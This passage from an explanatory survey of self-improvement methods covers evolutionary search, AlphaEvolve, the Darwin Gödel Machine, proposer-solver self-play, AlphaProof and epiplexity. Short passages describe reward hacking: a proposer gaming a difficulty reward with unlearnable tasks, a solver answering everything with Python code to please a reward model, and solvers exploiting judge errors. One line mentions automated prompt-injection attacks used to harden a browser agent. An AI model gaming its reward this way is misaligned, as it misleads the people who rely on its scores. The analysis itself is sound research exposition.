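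Too much copying can make all the models alike, and a noisy test can make a good model look weak. Xu and colleagues therefore changed only models in the bottom quarter, and replaced one of these only if it was far behind the best model. The method automates work that researchers otherwise do by hand between runs. Schmidhuber would not count such tuning as recursive self-improvement.

POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, evolves the tasks as well. It pairs each simulated two-legged walker with a terrain. The program makes new terrains by adding or changing features such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It then uses evolution strategies to improve each walker on its own terrain. It also regularly tests walkers on each other's terrains and replaces a terrain's current walker if another does better.

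Moving walkers between terrains helped them escape bad habits. One walker got across flat ground by dragging a knee. A copy of it on a terrain with stumps had to learn to stand up, and when the program moved that copy back to flat ground, it outperformed the original. POET also solved terrains that evolution strategies could not solve from scratch. But POET could make only the kinds of obstacle its designers had provided.

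### Language models as the source of variation

Random changes to code usually break it. A language model can suggest changes that are much more likely to run and to be useful, because it has learned from code that people wrote. The evolutionary algorithm then tests these changes and keeps the ones that work.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known system of this kind. A user writes a problem description, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed program. Language models modify good programs from a database, the evaluator scores the results, and the best go back into the database. Novikov and colleagues' technical paper of the same year reports a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method in use since 1969. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's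 computing resources on average, and it cut the training time of Gemini, the model it uses, by 1%. The Gemini result shows that an AI system can speed up AI development, but a 1% saving is far too small to set off rapid growth by itself.

Designing the evaluator can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. Evolution improves whatever the evaluator measures, even when that differs from what the user wanted.

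The method has spread beyond DeepMind. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025).

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved AI agents that write code. Their system is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the researchers tested each change on programming problems instead. An agent studies records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system keeps every working agent in an archive, even the weak ones, because they may have features that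 become useful later.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real software projects, up from 20% at the start. It had gained better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. In a separate run where the original agent made all the changes, progress leveled off early, so the improved agents were better at making further improvements. The new tools also helped a different language model, whose score rose from 19% to 59.5%.

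However, the language model's own weights never changed, and a single run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues also kept fixed the rules for choosing which agents to modify. Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by all its descendants, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that a 2026 system called Hyperagents can edit its own procedure for making changes.

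*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) makes candidates fight each other in Core War, a game in which short programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, a language model modifies programs until the search finds one that does well against all the previous champions. Neither AlphaEvolve nor the Darwin Gödel Machine makes its candidates fight each other.

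Kumar and colleagues compared the results with 294 programs written by people. Programs evolved against a single opponent could together defeat or match 283 of them, but each one alone defeated only about 28%. With more rounds and more past champions to beat, the programs became better all-round players, and separate runs began to produce programs that behaved alike. The improvement in all-round play agrees with evidence from video games that a varied set of past opponents makes self-play more robust, although each new champion has less influence as the list grows.

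The systems differ in what evolves and in where the score comes from:

| System | What evolves | What supplies the score | Do copies compete directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis's sorting networks | Networks and test cases | Whether the numbers end up in order | Networks against tests |
| Sims's creatures | Bodies and their controllers | Distances from the cube | Yes |
| Population-based training | Training settings, with weights copied | Tests or game results | Only in games |
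| POET | Terrains and walkers' weights | Progress in a simulator | No |
| Evolution strategies for language models | Model weights | An answer checker or other reward | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Program code | The user's evaluator | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's code and tools | Programming tests | No |
| Digital Red Queen | Core War programs | The game simulator | Yes |

### The argument from biological evolution

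Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, partly through competition between animals. Some forecasters conclude that engineers with enough computing power could do the same. They might need less computing power than evolution did, because they could select directly for intelligence rather than for surviving offspring.

*How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, examines the serious objection that our existence might tell us little about how many attempts evolution needs to produce intelligence. Whether intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in ten or only one in 10²⁰, a large enough universe would contain observers, and all of them would find that it had evolved on their own planet. Repeating evolution could take 10¹⁹ times as many attempts in the second case as in the first.

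How strong the objection is depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which is disputed. If they should reason as though they were picked at random from all observers who actually exist, the two cases are hard to tell apart. If they should favor theories under which more observers exist, the easier case becomes more likely.

Shulman and Bostrom also looked for evidence less distorted by this selection effect. Octopuses and crows evolved sophisticated problem-solving separately from our ancestors, and we could have existed without either. Their abilities suggest that some steps toward intelligence are not extremely rare accidents. This evidence covers only what happened after those lineages split from ours, and neither animal reached human-level intelligence. Still, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a probabilistic version of the original argument largely holds.

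Researchers still disagree about how much luck the evolution of intelligence required. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2021) argued from the timing of major steps, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, that intelligent life is probably very rare. Mills and colleagues (2025) replied that those steps may have had to wait for the right conditions on Earth, such as enough oxygen, and need not have been unlikely. The dispute matters less for AI because engineers don't have to repeat the origin of life. They would need to know how hard the later steps were, from simple nervous systems to human brains.

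Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the computing involved in a 2020 report on AI timelines. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at a typical moment since nervous systems appeared, most of them tiny, with brains doing about 10⁴ operations per second. Over roughly a billion years, or more than 10¹⁶ seconds, that gives

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations

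This is about 300 quadrillion times the estimate for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. Cotra gave her figure only 10% of the weight in her forecast and gave most of the rest to much lower estimates based on training neural networks. Her figure could be too high, because engineers could search more efficiently than evolution did, or too low, because it counts the computing in animals' brains but not the computing needed to simulate their bodies and surroundings.

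Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that we can infer little about the computing one process needs from the amount a very different process used, so biological figures can't predict when AI will arrive. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy's work on AI, replied that such estimates were useful for setting rough bounds, even if they couldn't identify a year. The 10⁴¹ figure is easier to defend as a rough bound than as a forecast, but it leaves out the computing needed to simulate the environment, so it isn't a firm upper limit.

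Recent evolutionary systems do little to support the idea of repeating evolution from scratch, because most of the strongest results come from improving models that had already learned from human text, or from using those models to suggest changes. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because AI might become transformative by automating AI research, which would require a narrower set of abilities than she had assumed.

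## How do language models train against themselves?

In most of these systems, one copy of a language model writes tasks, another copy attempts them, and a verifier decides which answers are right. Training rewards the first copy for tasks of suitable difficulty and the second for correct answers. Since 2025, such experiments have raised test scores in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, often by 5 to 10 percentage points, mostly in small models already trained on huge amounts of human text.

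### Why language is harder than Go

The rules of Go gave AlphaZero an opponent, a definite end to each game and a clear winner. Most uses of language have none of these. For example, two people can reasonably disagree about which of two letters is better. Researchers could make two copies of a model argue and let a third pick the winner, but that would reward arguments for being persuasive, whether or not they are true.

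A language model can also easily write a faulty task, such as a question that contradicts itself or has no answer. AlphaZero did not have this problem in Go, because every position it reached by legal moves was valid and had a best move.

One way around these problems is to have language models play games. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game. The model writes out its reasoning before each move, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser −1. The winner is as clear as in Go, but the method is useful only if reasoning learned in these games also helps on other tasks.

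The more common approach is to pair a proposer with a solver, like Sukhbaatar and colleagues' Alice and Bob.

### The proposer and solver loop

The details vary, but one round usually goes like this:

1. The proposer writes a batch of tasks, such as math questions or short programs.
2. The training program throws out tasks that are malformed.
3. The solver attempts each remaining task several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ.
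4. The verifier marks each attempt.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the solver's correct attempts more likely. It also makes the proposer more likely to write tasks of suitable difficulty.
6. The next round starts with the updated models.

For step 5, many systems use GRPO, which compares each attempt's score with the average for the same task. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts and two are right, so the average score is 0.25. The right attempts score 0.75 above average and become more likely, while the wrong ones score 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the solver learns nothing from the task.

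The proposer therefore has to find tasks that the solver sometimes gets right. A common reward for this is

proposer's reward = 1 − 2|p − ½|

where p is the solver's estimated success rate. If p is 0.5, the reward is 1. If p is 0.9, the distance from one half is 0.4 and the reward is only 0.2. It is zero for tasks that the solver always or never solves. Like the variance of a game's result, it is highest when success and failure are equally likely.

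The estimate of p can be misleading. In *Learning What to Practice* (2026), as in some earlier systems, p is estimated as the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer, because nobody has supplied the right one. Suppose ten attempts give 12 five times, 15 three times and 9 twice. The estimate is 0.5, so the proposer gets the full reward. But if the right answer is 15, the true success rate is 0.3, and the solver will be trained to answer 12.

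*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a reward that favors harder tasks. A task earns 1 − p, where p is the fraction of attempts that succeed, but it earns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds.

| Success rate p | Common reward | Absolute Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

This seems to encourage tasks that the solver almost never solves, but such tasks are risky for the proposer. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes eight attempts, it fails all of them with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the proposer then gets nothing. The expected reward is

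(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

which is highest when p is about 0.26. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) reports a best target of around 0.2 for its own reward, also with eight attempts.

A proposer can hit this target without teaching the solver anything. For example, it could ask for the remainder when an enormous scrambled number is divided by five. A solver that guesses will be right about a fifth of the time, which earns the proposer a high reward but gives the solver no skill to learn. According to the same paper, a capable enough proposer has several strategies that stop progress, whereas in zero-sum games such as Go and chess, players trying to win should keep exploring the game.

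### Ways to check an answer

Running code gives a reliable answer for many tasks. In Absolute Zero, each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The solver sees two parts and works out the third. It may predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. For the first two kinds of task, the proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python calculates the output. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice.

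However, many tasks cannot be turned into a short program. Even in software, tests usually cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, so wrong code can pass. *Propose, Solve, Verify* describes rewards based on such tests as brittle and replaces them with formal verification, in which a proof checker confirms that a program meets a written specification. The result is certain, but a useless program can still pass if the specification leaves out something the user wanted.

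Majority voting is a way to check answers without an outside tool. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had the solver answer each question many times and treated the most common answer as correct. This works when mistakes are scattered over many answers, but if the solver keeps making the same mistake, training reinforces it. According to VentureBeat, 79% of the majority answers were right in the first round, and the share fell as the questions got harder.

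Source documents let the proposer ask about things that the solver might not know. In SPICE, a 2025 system from researchers at Meta, the proposer reads a document and writes a question and answer based on it. The solver has to answer without seeing the document. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses SPICE as a baseline and describes its tasks as more diverse because they are based on documents. But documents contain errors, and the proposer can misread a document or write a question that makes sense only to someone who has it.

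A judging model can score almost anything, including advice and stories, but may prefer an answer for the wrong reasons. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 150 examples chosen to mislead judges through length, formatting or tone. Without written criteria, the models picked the better answer only 36% to 54% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. With written criteria, they were right 64% to 84% of the time. Judges probably do better on ordinary examples, but a solver in training will tend to find the cases where the judge is wrong.

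### Results on tasks with checkable answers

Most of these experiments use Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases openly. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights, and "Base" means that it has had its initial training on text but not yet learned to follow instructions. The last column gives the best or most informative comparison in each study. The studies used different tests, so scores cannot be compared between rows.

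| System | Starting model | Average score before | After self-play | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 48.6, best model trained on problems that people selected |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 27.1 | 34.6 | 30.8, same method with an untrained proposer |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 | 39.7, imitation of a larger model's games |
| SPADE | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50.2 | 58.3 | 53.0, a fixed set of training environments |

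The model in Absolute Zero trained only on code tasks that it had written, yet its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Other models trained on code gained less than one point in mathematics on average. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points with 3 billion weights, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

The comparison with human-selected problems is closer than the table suggests. The model that scored 48.6 started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B, whereas Absolute Zero's best result came from the version specialized in code. From the ordinary version, Absolute Zero scored lower, at about 46.8. In mathematics alone, the best model trained on human-selected problems scored 45.8, well ahead of Absolute Zero's 39.1. On this evidence, self-written tasks can compete with human-selected ones but are not clearly better.

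R-Zero trains the proposer and solver as two separate models that start as identical copies. According to its project page, the solver's mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds. The page also gives an overall average, which combines the mathematics score with three tests of general reasoning. Practicing on questions written by the original model, with no training of the proposer, raised this average from 27.1 to 30.8, about half of the total gain. Training the proposer to write questions at the limit of the solver's ability added the rest.

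SPIRAL is a better test of whether skills learned in competition are useful elsewhere, because its games have little to do with the mathematics and science tests. The model played about 51,000 games. Liu and colleagues also trained another copy to imitate 25,000 games played by a model eight times as large, and it improved only about half as much. Training on poker alone produced most of SPIRAL's gain, raising the average test score to 43.4.

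In SPIRAL, one model plays both sides of a game, which causes a problem when one side has an advantage. In tic-tac-toe, the first player has an advantage, so a win by that player is weaker evidence of good moves. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average of the results for each role in each game and compares new results with that average. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps.

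The gains may depend heavily on the starting model. SPIRAL improved Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 2 points. Absolute Zero improved a Llama model of the same size by 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points that model gained from training on human-selected mathematics problems. Earlier training to follow instructions may have left the Llama model in SPIRAL less room to improve, but that does not explain the result for Absolute Zero. Qwen's initial training may have suited these methods unusually well.

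SPICE's developers reported average gains of 8.9 points in mathematics and 9.8 in general reasoning across several models. The SPADE system takes up the idea of grounding tasks in human documents, but its proposer writes whole environments, with rules, several turns and a reward, where SPICE's writes single questions. The proposer also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward is based on

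average score with the hint − average score without it

In one environment about processing sound, the hint raised the solver's average score by 0.35, from 0.30 to 0.65. An environment gets no reward by this measure if it is impossible even with the hint or easy without it. This measure alone does not control difficulty well enough, so the actual reward gives 60% of its weight to whether the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time.

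Liu and colleagues found that human documents were essential to SPADE. They gave the proposer passages from 10,000 mathematics and 5,000 science documents. Without these passages, a measure of the environments' diversity fell from 0.68 to 0.04, meaning the proposer was writing nearly the same environment over and over.

SPADE's gains also differed greatly between tests. The model gained about 13 points on average on four sets of reasoning puzzles, which resemble its training games, but only about 3 on two mathematics competitions, a science exam and a coding test. In a separate experiment that used environments for practising with software tools, its score on one test of tool use, which was also similar to the training tasks, rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

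### Repairing software and searching the web

Software repair suits self-play because a model can create problems by breaking working code. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents* describes a system that does this and needs no human descriptions of bugs. One copy of the model introduces a bug into a real software project and weakens the existing tests so that they no longer catch it. The other copy has to fix the code, and the original tests show whether it has succeeded.

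The researchers trained a 32-billion-weight model from Meta this way. It gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on bugs that people reported, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro. It also consistently scored higher than a model trained with human-written bug reports and tests. People had written the projects, though, so the model had large amounts of realistic code to practice on.

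For web search, the proposer can start from a page, follow its leads through further searches and write a question whose answer it found on the way. The solver sees only the question. Dr. Zero, a system that Yue and colleagues introduced in January 2026, trains both roles from the same starting model. It matched or beat search programs trained on human-written questions and answers. The proposer's answer is only as reliable as the pages it used, and a question may have several correct answers even though the verifier accepts only one. Search Self-Play, a 2025 system, reduces this problem by giving a model all the pages the proposer found and keeping a question only if the model can answer it from them.

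### Tasks with no single right answer

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), Kuba, Gu and colleagues applied self-play to ordinary requests, such as explaining something or giving advice. A single Llama model with 3 billion weights acted as both the proposer, which wrote the requests, and the solver, which answered them. A reward model scored the answers. The proposer's reward was the negative of the solver's average score, so it got a higher reward for writing requests that the solver answered badly.

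The requests got harder during training. After 500 steps, one request was to explain how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,500 steps, another was for a new programming language in under 1,000 characters. But in some runs the exchange degenerated into nonsense. With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests with Python code because this scored well. The researchers then added a second score, from the original model, for clear requests and helpful answers. Both roles received this score, so the game was no longer zero-sum.

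In a comparison judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the resulting model's answers beat the original model's 40.6% of the time. The figure was 40.9% for a model trained on Alpaca, a set of requests that an older OpenAI model had generated from human-written examples. Both figures are below half because some comparisons were ties; the original model would win only about a third of comparisons with itself. In this one small model, self-play therefore did about as well as training on a standard set of requests. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* has since added tests in mathematics and coding.

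A fixed judge can also limit progress, because it stops being useful once it can no longer tell the solver's good answers from its better ones. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to do without a judge. Their proposer writes a question and a hint, and the solver answers once without the hint and once with it. The proposer's reward depends on how much the hint changes the solver's view of its first answer:

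δ = the average, over each word or part of a word in the first answer, of (log probability without the hint − log probability with the hint)

If δ is 0.05, for example, each word of the original answer is typically about 5% less likely once the solver has seen the hint. A large δ suggests that the question was hard and the hint was informative. The solver then learns to prefer the answer it gave with the hint. However, the formula does not check whether the hint is true, and a misleading hint can also change the probabilities a lot. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that answers given with hints are usually better.

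The gains after two rounds were small. The average score rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen's score on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 7.19% to 12.40%, which is only about one and a half more correct answers out of 30.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) kept the judge but trained it along with the proposer and the solver. To avoid training the judge on its own opinions, they chose pairs of answers where they expected one to be better. They assumed that the solver would answer a question better than the proposer, which has no training in answering, and that the solver would do better by breaking a task into parts than by answering all at once.

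They checked these assumptions by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers. It preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's 88% of the time at first and about 66% later. Splitting up a task usually produced a worse answer early in training, when the answer made from parts won only 21% of comparisons, but from the fourth round on it won more than half. The judge therefore learned from many wrong labels at first, although the pairs of solver and proposer answers gave it better guidance.

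J-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average from 44.9 to 54.4 on tests with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones, much larger gains than G-Zero's. J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero had peaked after two. When the researchers kept the judge fixed, the averages still reached 52.7 and 16.4, so training the judge made more difference on open-ended tasks. Much of the remaining gain probably came from the initial judge, a ready-made reward model based on preference data that people had helped to select.

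G-Zero and J-Zero both used R-Zero as a baseline, but they report opposite effects on instruction following. In G-Zero's tests, R-Zero lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's strictest instruction-following score from 43.1 to 37.6. In J-Zero's tests, the same score rose from 46.4 to 50.5. J-Zero also found R-Zero slightly better than G-Zero on open-ended tasks. Each team ran its rivals' methods itself, with its own settings, so small differences between these systems are weak evidence that one method is better.

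### What "zero data" means

The phrase "zero data" in several of these titles usually means that people supplied no new tasks or answers for this stage of training. The models still start with human knowledge, unlike AlphaZero. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. R-Zero's proposer can write a mathematics question because its earlier training included a great many of them.

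Absolute Zero shows that such a model needs very little new material. Zhao and colleagues gave it one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say that it could have started without even that. The model could do this because it could already write Python. Researchers also wrote the instructions for each role, chose the rewards and provided the verifier. Language Self-Play and J-Zero also drew on human preferences through their reward models.

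Human examples still help the proposer come up with varied tasks, because even a model trained on much of the internet tends to return to a few familiar kinds when it has to invent its own. Yu and colleagues had several leading models write 1,000 requests each and measured how many clearly different kinds there were. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12 kinds and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 11. Starting from a set of human-written requests raised the highest figure to 29.

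Some researchers have also tried to train language models by self-play from random weights, which is much closer to what AlphaZero did.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the closest successor to AlphaZero because a proof checker can verify its work with the same certainty that the rules of Go determine a winner. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. From the state of an unfinished proof, its network suggests next steps and estimates how much work remains. A tree search based on AlphaZero's explores the most promising steps, and the network learns from the proofs the search finds.

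AlphaProof also needed problems to practice on. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million mathematics problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements, with many versions of each problem. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn from them because it tried to prove or disprove each statement, and a proof of a mistranslated statement is still valid.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score. For each hard problem, AlphaProof generated many variations, some easier than the original, and trained on them for two to three days. People had first translated the competition problems into Lean by hand.

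AlphaProof has no opponent, so it is self-play only in a loose sense. Unlike AlphaZero, it began with human knowledge. DeepMind first trained its network on code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Its main advantage over R-Zero or Language Self-Play is that it cannot be rewarded for a wrong proof unless the checker has a bug. But the checker cannot verify that a Lean statement means the same as the original problem, and it cannot be used on questions that nobody can state precisely.

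### What the leading laboratories have disclosed

Most of these experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion weights. The companies behind the leading models have disclosed much less about their training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all said that they use reinforcement learning, but they do not appear to have said whether their main models train on tasks set by copies of themselves, or how much of the training uses such tasks.

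Companies have been more open about related methods:

- DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model describes reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The problems came from existing collections, so this was not self-play.
- Moonshot's July 2025 report on Kimi K2 describes a model that judges its own answers against written criteria when there is no definite right answer. It also practiced using tools on tasks that language models had generated. These are two parts of the self-play loop, but the report does not describe a proposer that learns from the solver's results.
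- DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 says that an automated system built more than 1,800 environments for training the model to use tools.
- OpenAI said in December 2025 that it uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser with hidden instructions. It then trains the agent to resist the attacks that succeed. Google DeepMind described a similar cycle of automated attack and further training for Gemini earlier that year.

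OpenAI's attacker and defender come closest of these to competitive self-play in a widely used product, although they cover only one narrow skill. Google DeepMind has also described SIMA 2, a 2025 system that plays video games. A Gemini model sets its tasks and scores its attempts, and SIMA 2 learns from that experience without further human demonstrations. DeepMind presented it as a research preview, separate from the main Gemini models.

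Meta's researchers worked on Language Self-Play, SPICE and the software-repair system, so at least one large company has invested in several forms of the method. Meta does not appear to have said whether it uses any of them to train its main models.

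## Can a model learn more from self-play than its data contains?

Self-play can teach a model things that nobody has written down, as long as its rules or data already imply them. It is one way to use computing power to work out those implications. But self-play cannot supply facts that the rules and data leave open, such as whether a new drug works. This matters because developers may soon run short of human text, and some researchers hope self-play can help replace it.

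### The puzzle

Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing tells us about another, has a rule called the data processing inequality. Suppose W is something we want to know, X is our data about it, and Y is anything we calculate from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I(X; W) is the number of bits that X reveals about W. For example, if a photograph of a car is so blurred that the license plate could be any of 1,000 numbers, no software can narrow them down from the photograph alone. It may produce a sharp picture, but it will have guessed the digits.

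A related result uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. The output of a short program run on a short input always has low Kolmogorov complexity, however long it is, because the program and its input already describe it. AlphaZero's rules and learning algorithm fit in a short program, and its random choices can come from a pseudorandom number generator with a short seed. By this measure, the finished network contains hardly more information than the program that trained it.

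Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that this conclusion overlooks what AlphaZero learned from self-play. It learned openings, tactics and the relative values of pieces, and needed megabytes of weights to store them.

### What the rules imply and what anyone can compute

The standard measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could find the best move in every Go position by brute force, so it would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games, although an observer with limited computing power would learn a lot from them.

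The number 8,051 is a smaller example. It is the product of exactly one pair of primes, 83 and 97. Naming them adds no information in the classical sense, because the number already determines them, but someone still has to find them. Much of cryptography relies on numbers so large that finding their prime factors would take impractically long.

AlphaZero's skill consists of consequences of the rules, which were fixed before it played, so it doesn't break the data processing inequality. The inequality does limit what it could learn about anything else. For example, it could not learn which openings Lee Sedol preferred, however many games of Go it played against itself.

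### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can get from data. They consider every program that predicts the data and runs within a time limit, and choose the one with the smallest total of

length of the program + bits still needed to specify the data, given its predictions

The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, a measure of structure. The remaining bits are its time-bounded entropy, which is whatever looks random to this learner. Suppose a dataset has a million bits and only three programs are fast enough:

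| Program | Its length in bits | Bits still needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the data as random | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Knows the main patterns | 50,000 | 800,000 | 850,000 |
| Knows some rare patterns too | 70,000 | 790,000 | 860,000 |

The second program gives the shortest total description, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits. A longer time limit might allow a program of 90,000 bits that leaves only 600,000 bits to specify. The epiplexity of the same data would then be 90,000 bits.

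Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. They take a network's loss on each new example when it first appears in training, subtract the finished network's loss on the same example, and add up the differences. The sum is close to zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. A long, steady decline gives a large sum. This rough method usually gives figures several times higher than a more rigorous one, although the two tend to agree on which datasets have more structure.

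Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show that computation can create structure. Each automaton is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbors. The researchers gave a language model a random row of 64 cells and had it predict the row after 48 updates.

| Rule | What the model learned | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
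|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A simple repeating pattern, very quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Nothing, because the result looked random | High | Low |
| 54 | More and more as training continued | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much that was worth learning. Anyone who wants to generate training data by computation therefore has to find the right programs.

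The order of the data can also affect how much a model learns, although in classical information theory it doesn't change the total information. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess records that gave the moves and then the final position, and others on records that gave the final position first. The second task is harder because the model has to work out how the game could have reached that position. With enough compute, the models trained on it had a higher loss but extracted more structure.

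The result also depends on what information the learner starts with. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated markets, points out that the epiplexity of a simulator's output can collapse if the learner also has the simulator's code. A model that had rule 54 built in and enough compute to run 48 updates would have nothing left to learn from the examples. AlphaZero is given the rules of Go, but it doesn't have enough compute to follow them through every possible game, so it still has plenty to learn.

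High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure a model learns will help with any particular task. For example, a model could learn a great deal about rule 54 without improving at chemistry.

### How search and checking turn computing into knowledge

A model gains nothing on average from training on its own answers if nothing separates the good ones from the bad. Suppose it answers a question "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Training on a "yes" pushes the model's raw score for that answer up by 0.1 units, while training on a "no" pushes it down by 0.9. The average push is

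0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Now suppose the right answer is "no" and a verifier removes the wrong answers. Every remaining example pushes the model toward "no", so the model improves. The verifier has done a calculation whose result the model didn't have, though it adds no facts about the outside world if it only applies fixed rules.

The computation needed to gain this knowledge depends on how good the model already is. If one attempt in 1,024 is right, the model needs about 1,024 attempts to find a correct answer, and learning that answer can reduce its loss by log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. If one attempt in a billion is right, it needs about a billion attempts to gain 30 bits. Blind guessing therefore becomes impractical as correct answers get rarer. Tree search reduces the computation by abandoning bad lines early, and an automatic curriculum reduces it by offering tasks the model already has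 some chance of solving.

The method works best when checking is much easier than solving. Someone who tries each prime in turn needs 23 divisions to find that 83 divides 8,051, but can check the answer with one multiplication. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) calls this difference the generator-verifier gap. Addition has almost no gap, because checking a sum means adding the numbers again. For such problems, the paper's system uses majority voting instead.

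AlphaZero had tree search, well-matched opponents and a cheap way to check who had won.

### Self-play with no human data

Most self-play for language models begins with a model that has already learned from trillions of words. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, from September 2026, describes an attempt to start with random weights instead. It uses two networks of the same design, a generator and a learner. The generator writes short programs, a simulated computer runs them, and the learner tries to predict the output one byte at a time. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, which can stand for a letter, part of a pixel or a moment of sound.

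The programming language has eight basic instructions, which move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract 1, repeat a section, read a random byte or write a byte. In principle, these are enough to express any computation. The researchers added ten shortcuts for common combinations, such as clearing a cell. They also ensured that any string of instructions the generator writes will run, for instance by ignoring unmatched brackets.

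In each round, the learner trains on the output of new programs, slightly altered copies of earlier successful ones, and some programs replayed from previous rounds. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write programs that earned a high reward.

Choosing that reward was difficult because there was no opponent to beat and no answer to check. The researchers first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can achieve that by mixing in random bytes. They eventually rewarded programs that extend the learner's recent progress. For each weight, the reward formula multiplies three numbers:

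- the slope of the learner's loss on the program's output
- the weight's current step size in training
- how far the weight has moved since the halfway point of training so far

The reward is the sum over all weights, ignoring any minus sign.

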